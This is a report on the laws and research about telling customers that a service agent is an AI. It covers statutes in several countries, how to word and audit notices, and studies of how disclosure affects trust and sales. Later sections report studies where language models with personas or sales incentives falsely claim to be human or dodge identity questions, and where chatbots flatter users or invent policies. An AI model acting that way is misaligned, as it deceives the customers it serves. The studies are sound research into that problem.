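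An undisclosed chatbot is therefore not automatically illegal. If it writes "I'm Sam, a real person on the support team", the company has made a false statement, and the FTC presumes that express claims like this are material. If the bot only has a human name, the agency must show that the name would mislead reasonable customers and that the truth would have mattered to them. It might have mattered to the woman disputing an $80 fee, but hardly to someone checking a store's opening hours.

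Customers cannot sue under Section 5, and the FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first violation of it. The FTC can order the company to stop, then seek penalties if the company disobeys. Every state has a consumer protection statute, and many of these statutes let customers sue. They apply to deceptive chatbots in Texas and Colorado too.

Phone calls have additional rules. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act restricts calls that use "an artificial or prerecorded voice", and in February 2024 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled that AI-generated voices count as artificial. A company generally needs a customer's consent before its AI agent calls them, and the agent must identify the company at the start of the call. People who receive unlawful calls can sue for $500 per call, or up to $1,500 if the violation was willful. The ruling covers calls the company makes, not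 calls from customers who reach an AI voice on its helpline. Since a Supreme Court decision in June 2025, trial courts no longer have to follow the FCC's interpretation of the act.

Callers can name their company without disclosing that they are using AI. In August 2024 the FCC proposed requiring callers to disclose AI-generated voices both when they ask for consent and at the start of each call. The proposal is not binding unless the commission adopts it.

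### Whether federal law will displace the state laws

Federal law can override state law, which lawyers call pre-emption. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but the order could not itself repeal them. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that EPIC has contested every federal pre-emption move since then and argues that neither a president nor an agency can erase state AI laws. EPIC is right about a president acting alone, but an agency can sometimes override state law, though only with authority from Congress.

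Congress could override state AI laws directly. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill to do so, described in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The bill would suspend state laws on AI development for three years, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). Maine's law would probably survive, because a rule that a shop must tell customers about its chatbot concerns the use of AI rather than its development, but much would depend on how the final text defined development.

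As of early December 2026, the state rules still stood. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects these differing rules to outlast the midterm elections but thinks the new Congress could set a federal standard. A company that ignores Maine's rule in the hope of pre-emption is relying on a law that Congress has not passed.

### South Korea, China and the United Kingdom

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on January 22, 2026. Companies that offer products or services using generative AI must notify users in advance, whether or not anyone would be misled. The implementing rules exempt cases where the use of AI is obvious. The act binds both developers and businesses that build services on others' AI, so a shop that offers customers a rented chatbot cannot safely rely on its vendor to give the notice. Companies that fail to notify users can be fined up to 30 million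 won (roughly $20,000), but the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

China's rules cover AI-generated content as well as conversations with AI. Its 2023 rules on synthetic content require a conspicuous label on services that simulate a person in text dialogue if the public could be confused. Under labeling measures in force since September 1, 2025, the provider can put the label at the beginning, middle or end of the text, or in the interface around the conversation. A line at the top of the chat window could therefore satisfy the rule for an AI agent, but that line would be missing if a human agent pasted AI-written text into an email.

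The United Kingdom has no general statute requiring chatbots to identify themselves. It relies on the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, whose consumer rules replaced the old unfair trading regulations in April 2025. The act's test for misleading practices is much the same as that in EU consumer law. Penalties are much heavier than in the American states, because the Competition and Markets Authority can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover without going to court first.

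### One refund chatbot under each law

Suppose an online clothing shop uses an AI agent called Emma to answer refund requests in its chat window. Emma's answers are true, but the shop doesn't tell customers that Emma is an AI, and no customer asks.

| Law | Is disclosure due, and when? | Who can act | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 1001 | No, because the shop is not deceiving customers about the content | State prosecutors | Up to $2,500 per violation |
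| New Jersey | Arguably, at the outset, if a refund is "in connection with" a sale | The state | $2,500, then $5,000, then $10,000 per offense |
| Maine | Yes, because Emma could pass for a person; the law fixes no moment | Attorney General; customers who lost money | Damages; up to $10,000 per intentional violation |
| Utah | Not until a customer clearly asks | Consumer protection division | Up to $2,500 per violation |
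| Colorado, SB 26-189 (from 2027) | No | Attorney General, if the act applied | Up to $20,000 per violation |
| Texas | No, because the shop is private | Attorney General, if the act applied | $10,000 to $12,000 if curable, $80,000 to $200,000 if not |
| FTC Act | Only if the silence misleads reasonable customers about something material | FTC | Order to stop; penalties for disobeying it |
| South Korea | Yes, in advance | Ministry of Science and ICT | Up to 30 million won after the grace period |
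| China | Yes, by a label on the text or in the chat interface | Cyberspace Administration and other regulators | Depends on the underlying law |
| United Kingdom | Only if hiding the AI is likely to change the average consumer's decision | Competition and Markets Authority, among others | Up to 10% of worldwide turnover |

Suppose a customer asks whether Emma is human, and Emma says yes. The shop has broken Utah's law, and the FTC could base a case on the express false claim. In California, if the shop instructed Emma to give that answer, it is good evidence that the shop meant to hide the AI. But SB 1001 probably still does not apply, because Emma's information about the refund is true.

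A shop that serves customers everywhere is unlikely to design a separate chat window for each law. One clear notice before the first message, repeated whenever the AI takes over from a person, would largely satisfy all of these laws.

### Should the law require intent?

Supporters of a narrow intent test worry about free speech. The first version of SB 1001 could have applied to a satirist whose automated account pretended to be a politician's dog. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, opposed that version partly because efforts to find undisclosed bots can force anonymous human speakers to prove that they are people. Limiting the law to deliberate deception about sales and votes avoids most of these problems. It also saves companies the cost of adding a notice to every automated message and saves customers from reading what they already know.

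These arguments are much weaker for a helpdesk than for a satirist. In *Zauderer* (1985), the Supreme Court allowed states to require plain factual statements in advertising if they are reasonably related to preventing deception and not unduly burdensome. "You are chatting with an AI" is plain and factual, and it takes one line. Maine's law also avoids needless notices without a test of intent, because it requires a notice only where a reasonable customer could be misled. However, companies have to guess what a reasonable customer would think.

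Intent to mislead is difficult to prove. A company can say that it named its bot Emma to sound friendly. A prosecutor would need internal evidence to show otherwise, such as records that the company removed its AI notice after finding in a test that customers bought more without it. Under SB 1001, the prosecutor would also have to show that the company knew the bot's message was deceptive.

That second requirement suited the bots of 2018 better than AI agents. People usually wrote the older bots' lines, so a court could find that the writer of a false line knew it was false. An AI agent composes its own replies. If it invents a generous returns policy and a customer buys a coat because of it, she has been deceived about both who was answering and the terms of the sale, but nobody at the company knowingly deceived her.

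A disclosure duty that applies regardless of intent can punish honest mistakes, such as a software update that stops the notice from loading for an afternoon. Lawmakers can address this by limiting the penalties instead of the duty. Maine reserves its civil penalties for intentional violations, and Texas gives violators sixty days to fix the violation before the Attorney General can sue.

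## How to word, place and test the notice

A provider can disclose that an AI agent is answering in the agent's first message, in a badge that stays on the screen, in a spoken statement, in a later reminder, or when the customer asks. Article 50(1) lets the provider choose among these, as long as the notice is clear and distinguishable and customers get it no later than their first interaction. The European Commission takes "clear" to mean noticeable, accessible and easy to understand, and "distinguishable" to mean easy to tell apart from everything around it. A notice in gray type between the privacy policy and the cookie settings would not be distinguishable, even if it were well worded.

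### What the notice has to say

The notice must tell customers explicitly that they are dealing with something artificial and not human. The European Commission suggests "You are interacting with an AI system" for screens and "This is an AI-powered assistant" for phone calls. The first wording is better because, in a mixed service, "AI-powered assistant" could describe a human agent who uses drafting software, and a half-listening caller may hear only "assistant".

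The Commission considers that word too ambiguous on its own. It also rejects several other common practices unless a proper notice accompanies them:

- A disclosure that appears only in the terms and conditions, in the documentation or behind a link. Texas lets its agencies use a hyperlink, so a notice that is lawful there can fail in the EU.
- A watermark or metadata that software can read but customers cannot see.
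- A general statement such as "Services on this website use AI". This would be true of a shop that uses AI only to sort its products, and it tells the customer nothing about who is answering her.
- A technical description such as "this system uses LLMs" (large language models). Many customers don't know the abbreviation, and those who do may still think that a person is using the system.
- A human-like name, photograph or avatar that may mislead customers.

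Cursor's AI agent first used the name "Sam", which was inadequate by this standard. Its later name, "Cursor's AI Support Assistant", at least includes the word "AI".

The notice must also suit the children, elderly people and people with disabilities who use a public helpdesk, so its wording should be simple. A blind customer can't use a colored icon unless her screen reader can read it aloud, so the Commission recommends combining text, sound and visual signs.

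### Where and when to put it

| Form | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| First message | Reaches customers before they rely on an answer | Scrolls out of sight, and a customer who returns the next day may not reread it |
| Persistent badge | Stays visible throughout the chat | Customers stop seeing it, and it becomes false if a human agent takes over and the badge remains |
| Spoken statement | Works without a screen | Callers can talk over it and cannot go back to it |
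| Reminder | Reaches customers who missed or forgot the first notice | Interrupts, and loses its effect if it comes too often |
| Answer to a direct question | Comes when the customer wants to know | Helps only customers who ask, and the AI agent may answer falsely |

The European Commission thinks a single prominent notice before the first interaction is likely to be enough for most services. The notice should appear at the start of each session and again for each new person. If a caller hands the phone to her husband halfway through, he needs his own notice because this is his first interaction with the AI and he did not hear the opening statement.

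The Commission expects periodic reminders in riskier settings, such as financial advice, insurance, legal assistance, health advice, complaints handling and services for vulnerable people. Complaints handling covers a large part of customer service, and a helpdesk often cannot tell at the start which conversations will become complaints. The woman with the $80 fee began by asking what the charge was, and one notice would be enough for that question. Once she disputed the fee, she was making a complaint, and the AI agent should probably have reminded her that it was an AI.

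The Commission sets no interval for reminders. Reminders make more sense when a question turns into a complaint, when customers return after a break, and just before they accept an offer or drop a claim than on a timer. A timer is the easiest to program, but it would interrupt customers at arbitrary moments and encourage what the Commission calls "banner blindness", the habit of ignoring notices that appear everywhere. For phone calls, the Commission suggests reminders after interruptions and when the AI's role changes, for example from taking a meter reading to selling a new contract.

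A badge doesn't need to be timed, but in a mixed service it should be attached to each message, because a badge on the whole window would mislabel the human agent's replies. The same applies to email, where the Commission's example is an AI label at the top of each message.

Phone calls have no obvious equivalent of a badge. Schneier and Raghavan (2025) proposed in *AIs and Robots Should Sound Robotic* that AI voices fill this role by sounding robotic for the whole call. They did not expect scammers to comply, but they thought most AI calls would use voice software from major companies, which could adopt the rule. A robotic voice would help a caller who missed the first sentence. It could not replace that sentence under the Guidelines, because the Commission does not consider distinctive sounds sufficient by themselves. A caller who doesn't know the convention might also just think the line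 was bad.

### Good and bad notices

Suppose a shop's chat window opens with a photograph of a smiling woman and this message: "Hi, I'm Emma from the support team! Our assistant service uses LLM technology to get you answers faster." The description of the technology may be true, but most customers will conclude that Emma is an employee with good software, because the name, the photograph and "support team" all suggest a person.

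A better message would be "You're chatting with an AI, not a person. I can track orders and explain charges." The shop should show it next to the text box before the customer types anything, and mark each of the AI agent's replies "AI". The words "not a person" rule out the reading that a person is using AI. The shop can keep the name Emma if the label reads "Emma (AI)", though a human persona creates a problem when customers ask what Emma is.

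A bad phone greeting might be: "Thank you for calling Northside Energy. We may record this call and use automated technology to improve our service. This is Emma, how can I help?" The disclosure is part of a recording notice that callers have learned to ignore, and "automated technology" could mean the phone menu. The next sentence makes the AI sound like a woman named Emma.

The company could say instead: "Northside Energy, hello. I'm an AI, not a person. What are you calling about?" This takes about five seconds. The caller hears that she is talking to an AI just before her turn to speak, when she is most likely to be listening. If she talks over the greeting, the AI agent should repeat that it is an AI in its next reply.

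### What people notice

People notice a prominent label, at least in an experiment. In the last week of July, just before Article 50 took effect, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 UK adults talk with a chatbot that argued for a government policy drawn from a list of 60. They measured each person's support for the policy before and after the chat. The chatbot worked the same way for everyone, and only the labels differed.

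The control group saw no label. A second group had to spend at least ten seconds on a card that carried the EU's "AI generated" badge and said that their conversation partner was an AI chatbot, not a person. Banners above and below the chat repeated the message. A third group saw the same card with the chatbot's purpose added. It disclosed the position the chatbot would argue for and its actual instructions, including one to hide its aim. This group's banner said that the chatbot "is instructed to change your opinion".

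| Group | Said afterward that they had seen the label | Average shift toward the policy, on a 100-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| No label | 29.5% (falsely) | 12.6 points |
| AI named | 97.8% | 13.1 points |
| AI and its purpose named | 79.1% (the statement of purpose) | 6.3 points |

Asking customers whether they saw a notice can overstate how many did. The first row shows that 29.5% of the control group remembered an AI label that nobody had shown them. Suppose 60% of a shop's customers say they saw its notice, and that those who missed it misremember at the same rate. If *s* is the share who really saw it, then *s* + 0.295(1 − *s*) = 0.60, so *s* is about 43%. The same correction lowers the result for the prominent label only slightly, from 97.8% to about 97%. A shop should measure its own rate of false memories by surveying some customers before it adds the notice, because its customers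 may differ from paid survey participants.

About one in five people shown the longer notice did not recall its statement of purpose, even though the card stayed on the screen for at least ten seconds. A company whose notice says several things should put "AI" first.

### What the notice changes

Telling people they were talking to an AI made no measurable difference to how far the chatbot shifted their opinions. After adjusting for people's starting views, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr could rule out an effect larger than 3.7 points in either direction. Telling people the chatbot's purpose cut the shift roughly in half. People who knew the purpose also thought of more counterarguments and rated the conversation as more manipulative.

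The likely reason is that people already knew they were talking to an AI. Even in the control group, 98% said they had been talking to an AI chatbot. The experiment is therefore of limited use to a helpdesk, where the trouble starts when customers take an AI for a person, as Cursor's did. A label could matter much more to someone who is mistaken. Separate experiments test how disclosure affects sales and satisfaction.

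The finding about purpose applies more directly. Many companies could use an AI agent to talk customers out of canceling a subscription. Telling those customers "I'm an AI" would probably do little to help them resist, because they still wouldn't know what the company has told the AI to do. "I'm an AI, and I'm here to offer you reasons to stay" would help more. Article 50(1) does not require companies to disclose this purpose, and they have a reason not to, because people in the experiment who learned the chatbot's purpose also favored stronger penalties for the campaign behind it. The experiment doesn't show which information made the difference, because the card revealed the aim, the method and the concealment together.

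Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, tested labels for a different problem, sycophantic AI, which flatters users and agrees with them even when they are wrong. The researchers asked 2,610 people to discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot instructed to treat their behavior as reasonable and justified. One group saw no label, and the others saw one of three banners throughout the chat. The plainest read "This chatbot is AI, not human." The second warned that the chatbot might agree with users even when they were wrong, and the third added that this had harmed people's relationships and well-being.

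The plain banner had no detectable effect on anything the researchers measured. The two warnings made people trust the chatbot a little less and see it as less objective, by 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations. But people who saw the warnings were about as sure they had been in the right, and about as unwilling to make amends, as people who saw no label. The results don't rule out a small effect on how right people felt, of up to about 0.2 standard deviations.

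Ibrahim and colleagues ask whether the warning that a chatbot "may make mistakes" is similarly weak, but they didn't test it. It might work better in customer service, because a false statement about a refund policy is easier to check than a flattering account of a quarrel. Still, a company should not rely on it to stop customers from believing an invented policy. Customers who saw the warning under Sam's emails might have known that Sam was an AI, still believed the policy, and canceled their subscriptions.

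Both experiments suggest that the notice corrects mistakes about who is answering, which is what the law requires. It does little to make people skeptical of the answers, so the company still has to make them accurate.

### Whether AI agents admit what they are

The company that runs the service has to provide any AI label, and it may forget to when it opens a new channel. On the phone there is nowhere to display one. *Disclosure by Design* (Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues, 2026) therefore argues that the model itself should say it is an AI whenever someone asks directly. Its lead researchers work at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. The paper rejects using a fixed code phrase that would always get a truthful answer, because people would have to know the phrase and small variations might not work.

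They then tested whether models already behave this way. They asked six text models 20 versions of the question, such as "Are you a human?", under 35 sets of instructions, and repeated each combination ten times, for a total of 7,000 cases per model. Two of the models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Hume's EVI, also handle speech, so the researchers had six synthetic voices ask them the questions, which brought the voice test to 42,000 cases. They counted only a clear admission as disclosure, so evasive answers were failures.

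When set up as plain "helpful assistants", most of the text models disclosed that they were AI almost every time, though EVI did so much less often. When the instructions gave the model a human name, age and sex, the disclosure rate fell below 50% in most text models. It fell further when the instructions also told the model to stay in character. Longer persona descriptions generally lowered the rate too, even when they did not mention how to answer questions about identity. A deployer's instructions can also suppress disclosure almost entirely.

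The effect of a persona matters most for honest companies. A shop that calls its AI agent Emma and writes a paragraph about her cheerful personality may only want friendlier replies, but it may also have made the agent more likely to claim to be human. Diep (2025), in *Self-Transparency Failures in Expert-Persona LLMs*, studied the same conflict between keeping a persona and disclosing that it is an AI in sixteen models with professional personas, where a false impression could lead people to treat AI output as a licensed expert's advice.

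The shop also cannot assume that instructing the assistant to disclose that it is an AI when asked will solve the problem. Gausen and colleagues tested such an instruction. With GPT-4o, it helped in every voice condition, but in text it helped only the plain assistant. With EVI, it helped in text but made almost no difference in voice.

In June 2026 the same team published a larger test, *RealityTest* (2026), with questions from real people. They gave 784 participants from 49 countries the last line of an imagined conversation and asked what they would say next to find out whether they were dealing with an AI. The 3,152 replies, typed or spoken in five languages, were far more varied than the questions researchers and AI models had written for earlier tests. Only 31% asked directly. Another 18% asked about the other party's life, for example "Are you married?", and 11% asked for something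 a machine might be unable to do, such as a video call. The replies contained no explicit test in 37% of cases.

The researchers then asked the direct questions of 17 text models and 6 speech models playing roles such as a bank's customer service agent, a companion or a scammer. The text models disclosed that they were AI in 8% to 92% of cases, and the speech models in 10% to 57%.

| Text model | Admitted to being AI when asked directly |
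|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 92% |
| GPT-5.1 | 86% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 66% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 52% |
| GPT-4o | 13% |

Google's models had some of the lowest scores in both text and speech. The scores are averages over all roles, and models were more honest as service agents than as scammers, so a helpdesk can expect somewhat better results than those in the table. Developers have since released newer models.

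The wording of the question affected the results more than the choice of model did. In text, wording accounted for 26% of the variation and the model for 18%. In speech, the figures were 37% and 10%. Even Claude Haiku 4.5, the best performer, admitted to being AI less than half the time for a substantial number of questions. A company that tests its AI agent only by repeating "Are you an AI?" therefore learns mostly how the agent responds to that wording, even if every answer is honest.

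The two tests gave opposite results for voice. In the first, GPT-4o disclosed that it was an AI more often in voice than in text. In *RealityTest*, the four models tested both ways disclosed it 1 to 10 percentage points less often in speech. The spoken and written questions in *RealityTest* were different, which could explain part of the gap. A company cannot infer its phone agent's behavior from its chat agent's.

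A model may also falsely claim to be human without being given a persona or told to lie. In *Is This a Bot?*, Wynne tested eight flagship models on tasks they could do better by passing as human, and seven claimed to be human by default. An AI sales agent told to close as many deals as possible could face a similar incentive.

Companies can rely less on the model by adding a filter, a separate program that recognizes questions about identity and inserts a fixed, truthful answer. Gausen and colleagues note that developers can update filters quickly, without retraining the model, but unusual wording can get past a filter.

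Indirect questions are harder to handle. Under the rules Gausen and colleagues propose, a model need not disclose that it is an AI when someone asks what its childhood was like, because this leaves people free to enjoy role-play. A helpdesk in the EU needs a stricter rule, because the Commission also expects disclosure to customers who merely seem confused. A customer who interrupts a refund request to ask whether Emma is married is probably trying to find out whether Emma is human, so Emma should say that she is an AI.

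### How to audit the notice

Suppose an auditor holds 300 test conversations with a company's AI agent. The notice appears every time, and the agent always says it is an AI when asked. This is a good result, but the failure rate could still be above zero.

If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of *n* conversations in a row without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance drops to 5%. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, the bound is about 3/*n*. For 300 conversations, that is 3/300, or 1%. A service that handles a million conversations a year could fail in 10,000 of them and still have about a one-in-twenty chance of passing the audit.

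| Test conversations without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Possible failures in a million conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |

Software can run thousands of these conversations and grade the replies, but people should check some of the grades. Gausen and colleagues compared their automated grader with human judgments on 200 replies and found two disagreements. If the auditor finds one failure in 300 conversations, the upper bound on the failure rate rises to about 1.6%. The company should then fix the cause and run a new set of tests, since repeating only the failed conversation would show little about the rest.

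The calculation is valid only if the test conversations are independent and resemble the real ones. Three hundred copies of the same question in the same English chat window do not meet that condition. Even a random sample can miss a serious problem in a small part of the service. If 2% of conversations are phone calls that return to the AI after a human agent has spoken, a random sample of 300 will contain about six of them. If all six succeed, the upper bound on the failure rate for those calls is still 39%.

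The auditor should therefore test the riskier kinds of conversation separately, with enough cases in each:

- **Voice calls**, including some in which the caller interrupts the greeting.
- **Every language the company serves.** Language explained only 1% to 3% of the variation in *RealityTest*, but that test covered five widely spoken languages and did not examine companies' notices, which someone may have forgotten to translate.
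- **Conversations after a handoff** in either direction, when an old label may still be on the screen.
- **Long conversations.** After 20 turns, the researchers behind *RealityTest* found that the same model could become more honest, less honest or neither, depending on the subject.
- **Indirect questions and complaints**, with wording taken from the company's own past conversations.

With 300 conversations in each of these five groups, or 1,500 in total, the auditor could put a 1% bound on each group. The auditor should also read the AI agent's instructions, because a persona or sales target in them can explain failures found in testing and help the auditor decide where to look for others.

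A clean result applies only to the system the auditor tested. The company should repeat the audit when it rewrites the instructions or when its vendor changes the underlying model, even if the new model comes from the same developer. In *RealityTest*, the admission rates of two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-5.1, differed by 73 percentage points.

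## How disclosure changes purchases, trust and satisfaction

Companies that hesitate to disclose an AI agent usually fear that customers will buy less from it or trust it less. The size of this loss varies widely. In a 2019 experiment on phone sales, telling customers at the start that they were talking to a machine cut purchases by about 80%. A later experiment on calls to truck drivers found a much smaller loss, and customers' general resistance to AI has shrunk since then. Little of the evidence covers current AI agents answering routine helpdesk questions, so companies have to estimate the loss there from related cases.

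### What the pooled studies show

Gelbrich, Roschk and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Versus Human Agents*, pooled 943 results from 327 studies that compared customers' responses to human agents with their responses to robots, chatbots or algorithms. They expressed each difference as a correlation, *r*. A negative value means that customers responded worse to the machine, and by convention 0.1 is a small effect and 0.5 a large one. The results for chatbots were:

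| What the studies measured | *r* | Distinguishable from zero? |
|---|---|---|
| Opinion of the agent, such as trust in it | −0.24 | Yes |
| Perceived competence of the agent | −0.13 | Yes |
| Perceived warmth of the agent | −0.05 | No |
| Opinion of the company, such as attitude to the brand | −0.06 | Yes |
| Intentions toward the company, such as planning to buy | −0.09 | Yes |
| Behavior toward the company, such as buying | −0.06 | No |

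Gelbrich and colleagues conclude that customers may be skeptical of automated agents but buy from them as they would from people. There is too little evidence to support that conclusion for chatbots. The last row is based on only seven results, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.33 to +0.21, so a substantial loss of sales is still possible.

A second meta-analysis, *Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025), covers 440 results from 76,142 people. On average, people responded to AI 0.21 standard deviations less favorably than to humans. The accompanying tables, *Descriptive Statistics*, show that the gap narrowed from 0.42 standard deviations in studies published from 2015 to 2019 to 0.12 in those published since 2020. In the newer studies, people judged AI to be about as competent as humans, but their feelings were still 0.17 standard deviations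 less favorable and their behavior 0.19.

Zehnle and colleagues' tables only partly support their claim that resistance is weaker in more realistic studies. The gap was 0.14 in studies that measured actual behavior and 0.23 in the others, but that difference could be due to chance. In field settings the gap was 0.25, no smaller than elsewhere. Whether the human in the comparison was an expert mattered more. People responded less favorably to AI than to an expert, with a gap of 0.27, but about equally to AI and to a non-expert. Many customers who contact a helpdesk reach a new employee rather than an expert.

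Both meta-analyses compare AI with humans, whereas measuring a disclosure penalty requires comparing the same AI with and without a notice. Their results are still relevant, because if customers treat a known AI almost as well as a known human, a company has little to gain by passing its AI off as human. Neither analysis includes studies from after 2023, so few of the studies can have tested anything like today's AI agents.

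### Experiments with real customers

Xu, Dai and Yan (2026), in *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design*, measured the negative effect of disclosure itself. YunYou Freight, a Chinese truck-sharing platform, used a voice bot to phone drivers, describe a load and ask whether they could take it. The researchers randomly assigned 11,000 drivers to six versions of the call. The bot introduced itself as the dispatcher in the ordinary version, while in the disclosed version it first said that it was "an AI customer service from YunYou Logistics".

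Disclosure lowered drivers' response rate by about 11 percentage points. But it had no detectable effect on the share willing to take the load, according to the online appendix by Xu and colleagues. The estimate was a rise of 0.8 points, with a plausible range from a fall of 2.4 to a rise of 4.0. So most of the drivers who dropped out would probably have turned the load down anyway.

Other versions of the bot used interjections such as "super" and fillers such as "um". Without disclosure, using both raised the response rate by about 7 points and willingness to take the load by 13. With disclosure, the response rate was about the same as for the ordinary bot, and willingness rose by 15 points. Xu and colleagues attribute the improvement to greater trust. Some drivers may also have missed or forgotten the notice, because the bot called itself "the dispatcher" moments after saying it was an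 AI and then hesitated like a person. A company in the EU that copied this script would risk giving an unclear notice.

The platform had adopted the more human-sounding bot by the end of 2022, so this experiment also predates current AI agents. In newer experiments, customers make contact themselves. *Selling in the Wild* (2026) sets out a comparison between Javo, an AI sales agent that discloses in its greeting that it is an AI, and online shops' own live-chat staff working their normal shifts. Javo passes if the researchers can rule out, with 95% confidence, that it sells at least 10% less per conversation than the staff. For example, if staff sell to 20 of every 100 visitors they chat with, the data must rule out that Javo sells to 18 or fewer.

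Disclosure makes this comparison harder. Some visitors who see the word "AI" may never start a chat, and those who do may be keener to buy, which would make Javo look better than it is. The researchers therefore also compare sales between all visitors assigned to Javo and all those assigned to the staff, whether or not they chatted. A shop can use this design to decide whether to use a disclosed AI agent in place of its staff, but not to isolate the effect of the notice, because Javo and the staff also differ in speed and skill.

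The alternative to an AI agent is often no answer. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025) describes an experiment in September and October 2023 involving 44,614 customers of an online retailer who asked for help before buying. One group reached an AI agent, and the other received an automatic message that customer service was unavailable. Smaller sellers on the platform often face that choice because they cannot afford to answer customers immediately in several languages. A shop with nobody on duty at night may lose some sales by disclosing its AI agent, but it should weigh that loss against the sales it would lose by not replying.

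Better wording might reduce the penalty. Grabe and Lübke (2025), in *Justification for AI Use*, registered a field experiment on fully automated service calls in which some callers hear an extra sentence explaining the benefits of the AI. They planned to measure how many callers hang up immediately, stay on the line or transfer to a human agent. These measures are useful for a helpdesk, where most customers aren't buying anything.

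### Where the 80% figure comes from

For *Machines vs. Humans*, Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019) worked with a financial services company that phoned more than 6,200 customers to sell them loans. Each customer got a call from a proficient worker, an inexperienced worker or a voice chatbot. The chatbot disclosed that it was a machine at the start, after the conversation, after the purchase or not at all, according to INFORMS's *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Sales by Four Times*. The company assigned customers to these conditions at random, and the calls were highly structured.

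The undisclosed chatbot sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. When it disclosed at the start that it was a chatbot, purchases fell by 79.7%. If the undisclosed chatbot made 100 sales, the same number of calls would therefore bring:

| Who called | Sales |
|---|---|
| Undisclosed chatbot | 100 |
| Proficient worker | About 100 |
| Inexperienced worker | About 25 |
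| Chatbot that disclosed at the start | About 20 |

When customers knew they were talking to a chatbot, it did about as well as an inexperienced worker. They were curt and ended their calls sooner. They also thought it less knowledgeable and less empathetic, although the same chatbot had matched the best staff when customers didn't know. The fall in purchases held up when Luo and colleagues checked whether early hang-ups could explain it. Customers who had experience with AI or who learned later that it was a chatbot reacted less strongly.

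These results are a poor guide to customer service in 2026. The company was calling people who had not asked for a loan, and learning that the caller was a chatbot gave them an easy reason to hang up. A customer who contacts a helpdesk about a missing parcel has a reason to stay on the line because she still needs the problem solved. A loan is also a bigger commitment than most service requests. In 2019, many people knew talking machines mainly from phone menus and unwanted sales calls. Billions of people have since used tools such as ChatGPT, and Luo and colleagues' results suggest that this experience should soften the reaction to disclosure.

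Experience can also make customers react worse to a notice, for example if they have spent a week trying to get past the company's AI agent. The 2019 figure is most relevant to companies that still make unsolicited sales calls, and even they should run their own test before relying on it.

### Routine requests, high stakes and failures

Customers seem to mind AI less when little is at stake. In *Trust me, I'm a bot*, Mozafari, Weiger and Hammerschmidt asked people to imagine moving house and having to transfer their electricity contract. Participants read a chat in which "Leon" handled the request. In the high-stakes version, they would have to pay a much higher rate if the transfer failed. In a second experiment, with ordinary stakes, Leon sometimes failed to help. After the chat, the researchers told half the participants that Leon was a chatbot. Everyone then rated their trust in Leon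 from 1 to 7.

| Situation | Not told about the chatbot | Told after the chat |
|---|---|---|
| Problem solved, low stakes | 6.33 | 6.26 |
| Problem solved, high stakes | 6.56 | 6.10 |
| Problem not solved | 3.55 | 4.06 |

Disclosure made no reliable difference when a routine request went well. It lowered trust when the stakes were high and raised it when the AI failed. Participants who trusted the AI more were also more inclined to stay with the company.

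These findings are tentative. Each experiment kept only about 200 participants, and the differences in the effect between situations fell just short of statistical significance. Many participants had also guessed that they were dealing with a chatbot. In the first experiment, those not told gave an average answer of 3.0 on a scale from 1 (chatbot) to 7 (human). The experiments therefore partly compared people who suspected a chatbot with people who knew.

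A review of 163 studies, described in MIT's *How we really judge AI*, supports the same conclusion about routine requests. It suggests that people's preferences depend on how capable they think the AI is and whether they think the matter needs personal treatment. A question about a delivery date doesn't need it, but the woman who disputed an $80 fee wanted someone to consider her own argument, so she might well object to an AI agent even if it could explain the fee perfectly.

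Disclosure may have raised trust after a failure because it gave customers an explanation. Participants who learned that Leon was a chatbot did not rate it as more competent, but they rated its honesty and goodwill about 0.8 points higher. They may have blamed a person's failure to help on unwillingness and a chatbot's on inability. Gelbrich and colleagues found a similar pattern across many studies, in which the gap between chatbots and humans narrowed when the outcome was bad. A company can't disclose only in the conversations that will fail, but it should weigh this benefit against any loss in the ones that succeed.

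In *Blame the Bot*, Crolic, Thomaz and colleagues (2022) analyzed chats from an international telecommunications company and ran four experiments. Customers who arrived angry were less satisfied with a human-like chatbot than with a plainer one, and they thought less of the company afterward. Other customers did not react this way. The researchers attribute the effect to expectations that a human-like chatbot raises and then fails to meet. Gelbrich and colleagues likewise found that a human-like appearance put chatbots at a greater disadvantage to human agents, although giving the chatbot a name reduced that disadvantage. Companies therefore have a commercial reason, as well as a legal one, to avoid using a photograph of a person for a chatbot that handles complaints.

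### Dislike, doubt and deception

Customers may react badly to learning that an agent is an AI because they dislike dealing with machines, doubt that this one can help, or feel deceived if they find out late. A company can ease doubts with good service and disclose the AI at the start so that customers don't feel deceived, but it can do little about dislike except offer a human agent.

| Explanation | An experiment that would isolate it | Result that would support it |
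|---|---|---|
| Dislike of AI | Show people identical replies labeled "human" or "AI", with proof that the AI performs well | The AI label still lowers ratings |
| Doubt about competence | Give only some customers evidence of the AI agent's record before it helps them | The penalty shrinks for those customers |
| Sense of deception | Tell some customers at the start and others at the end | Those told at the end trust the company less |

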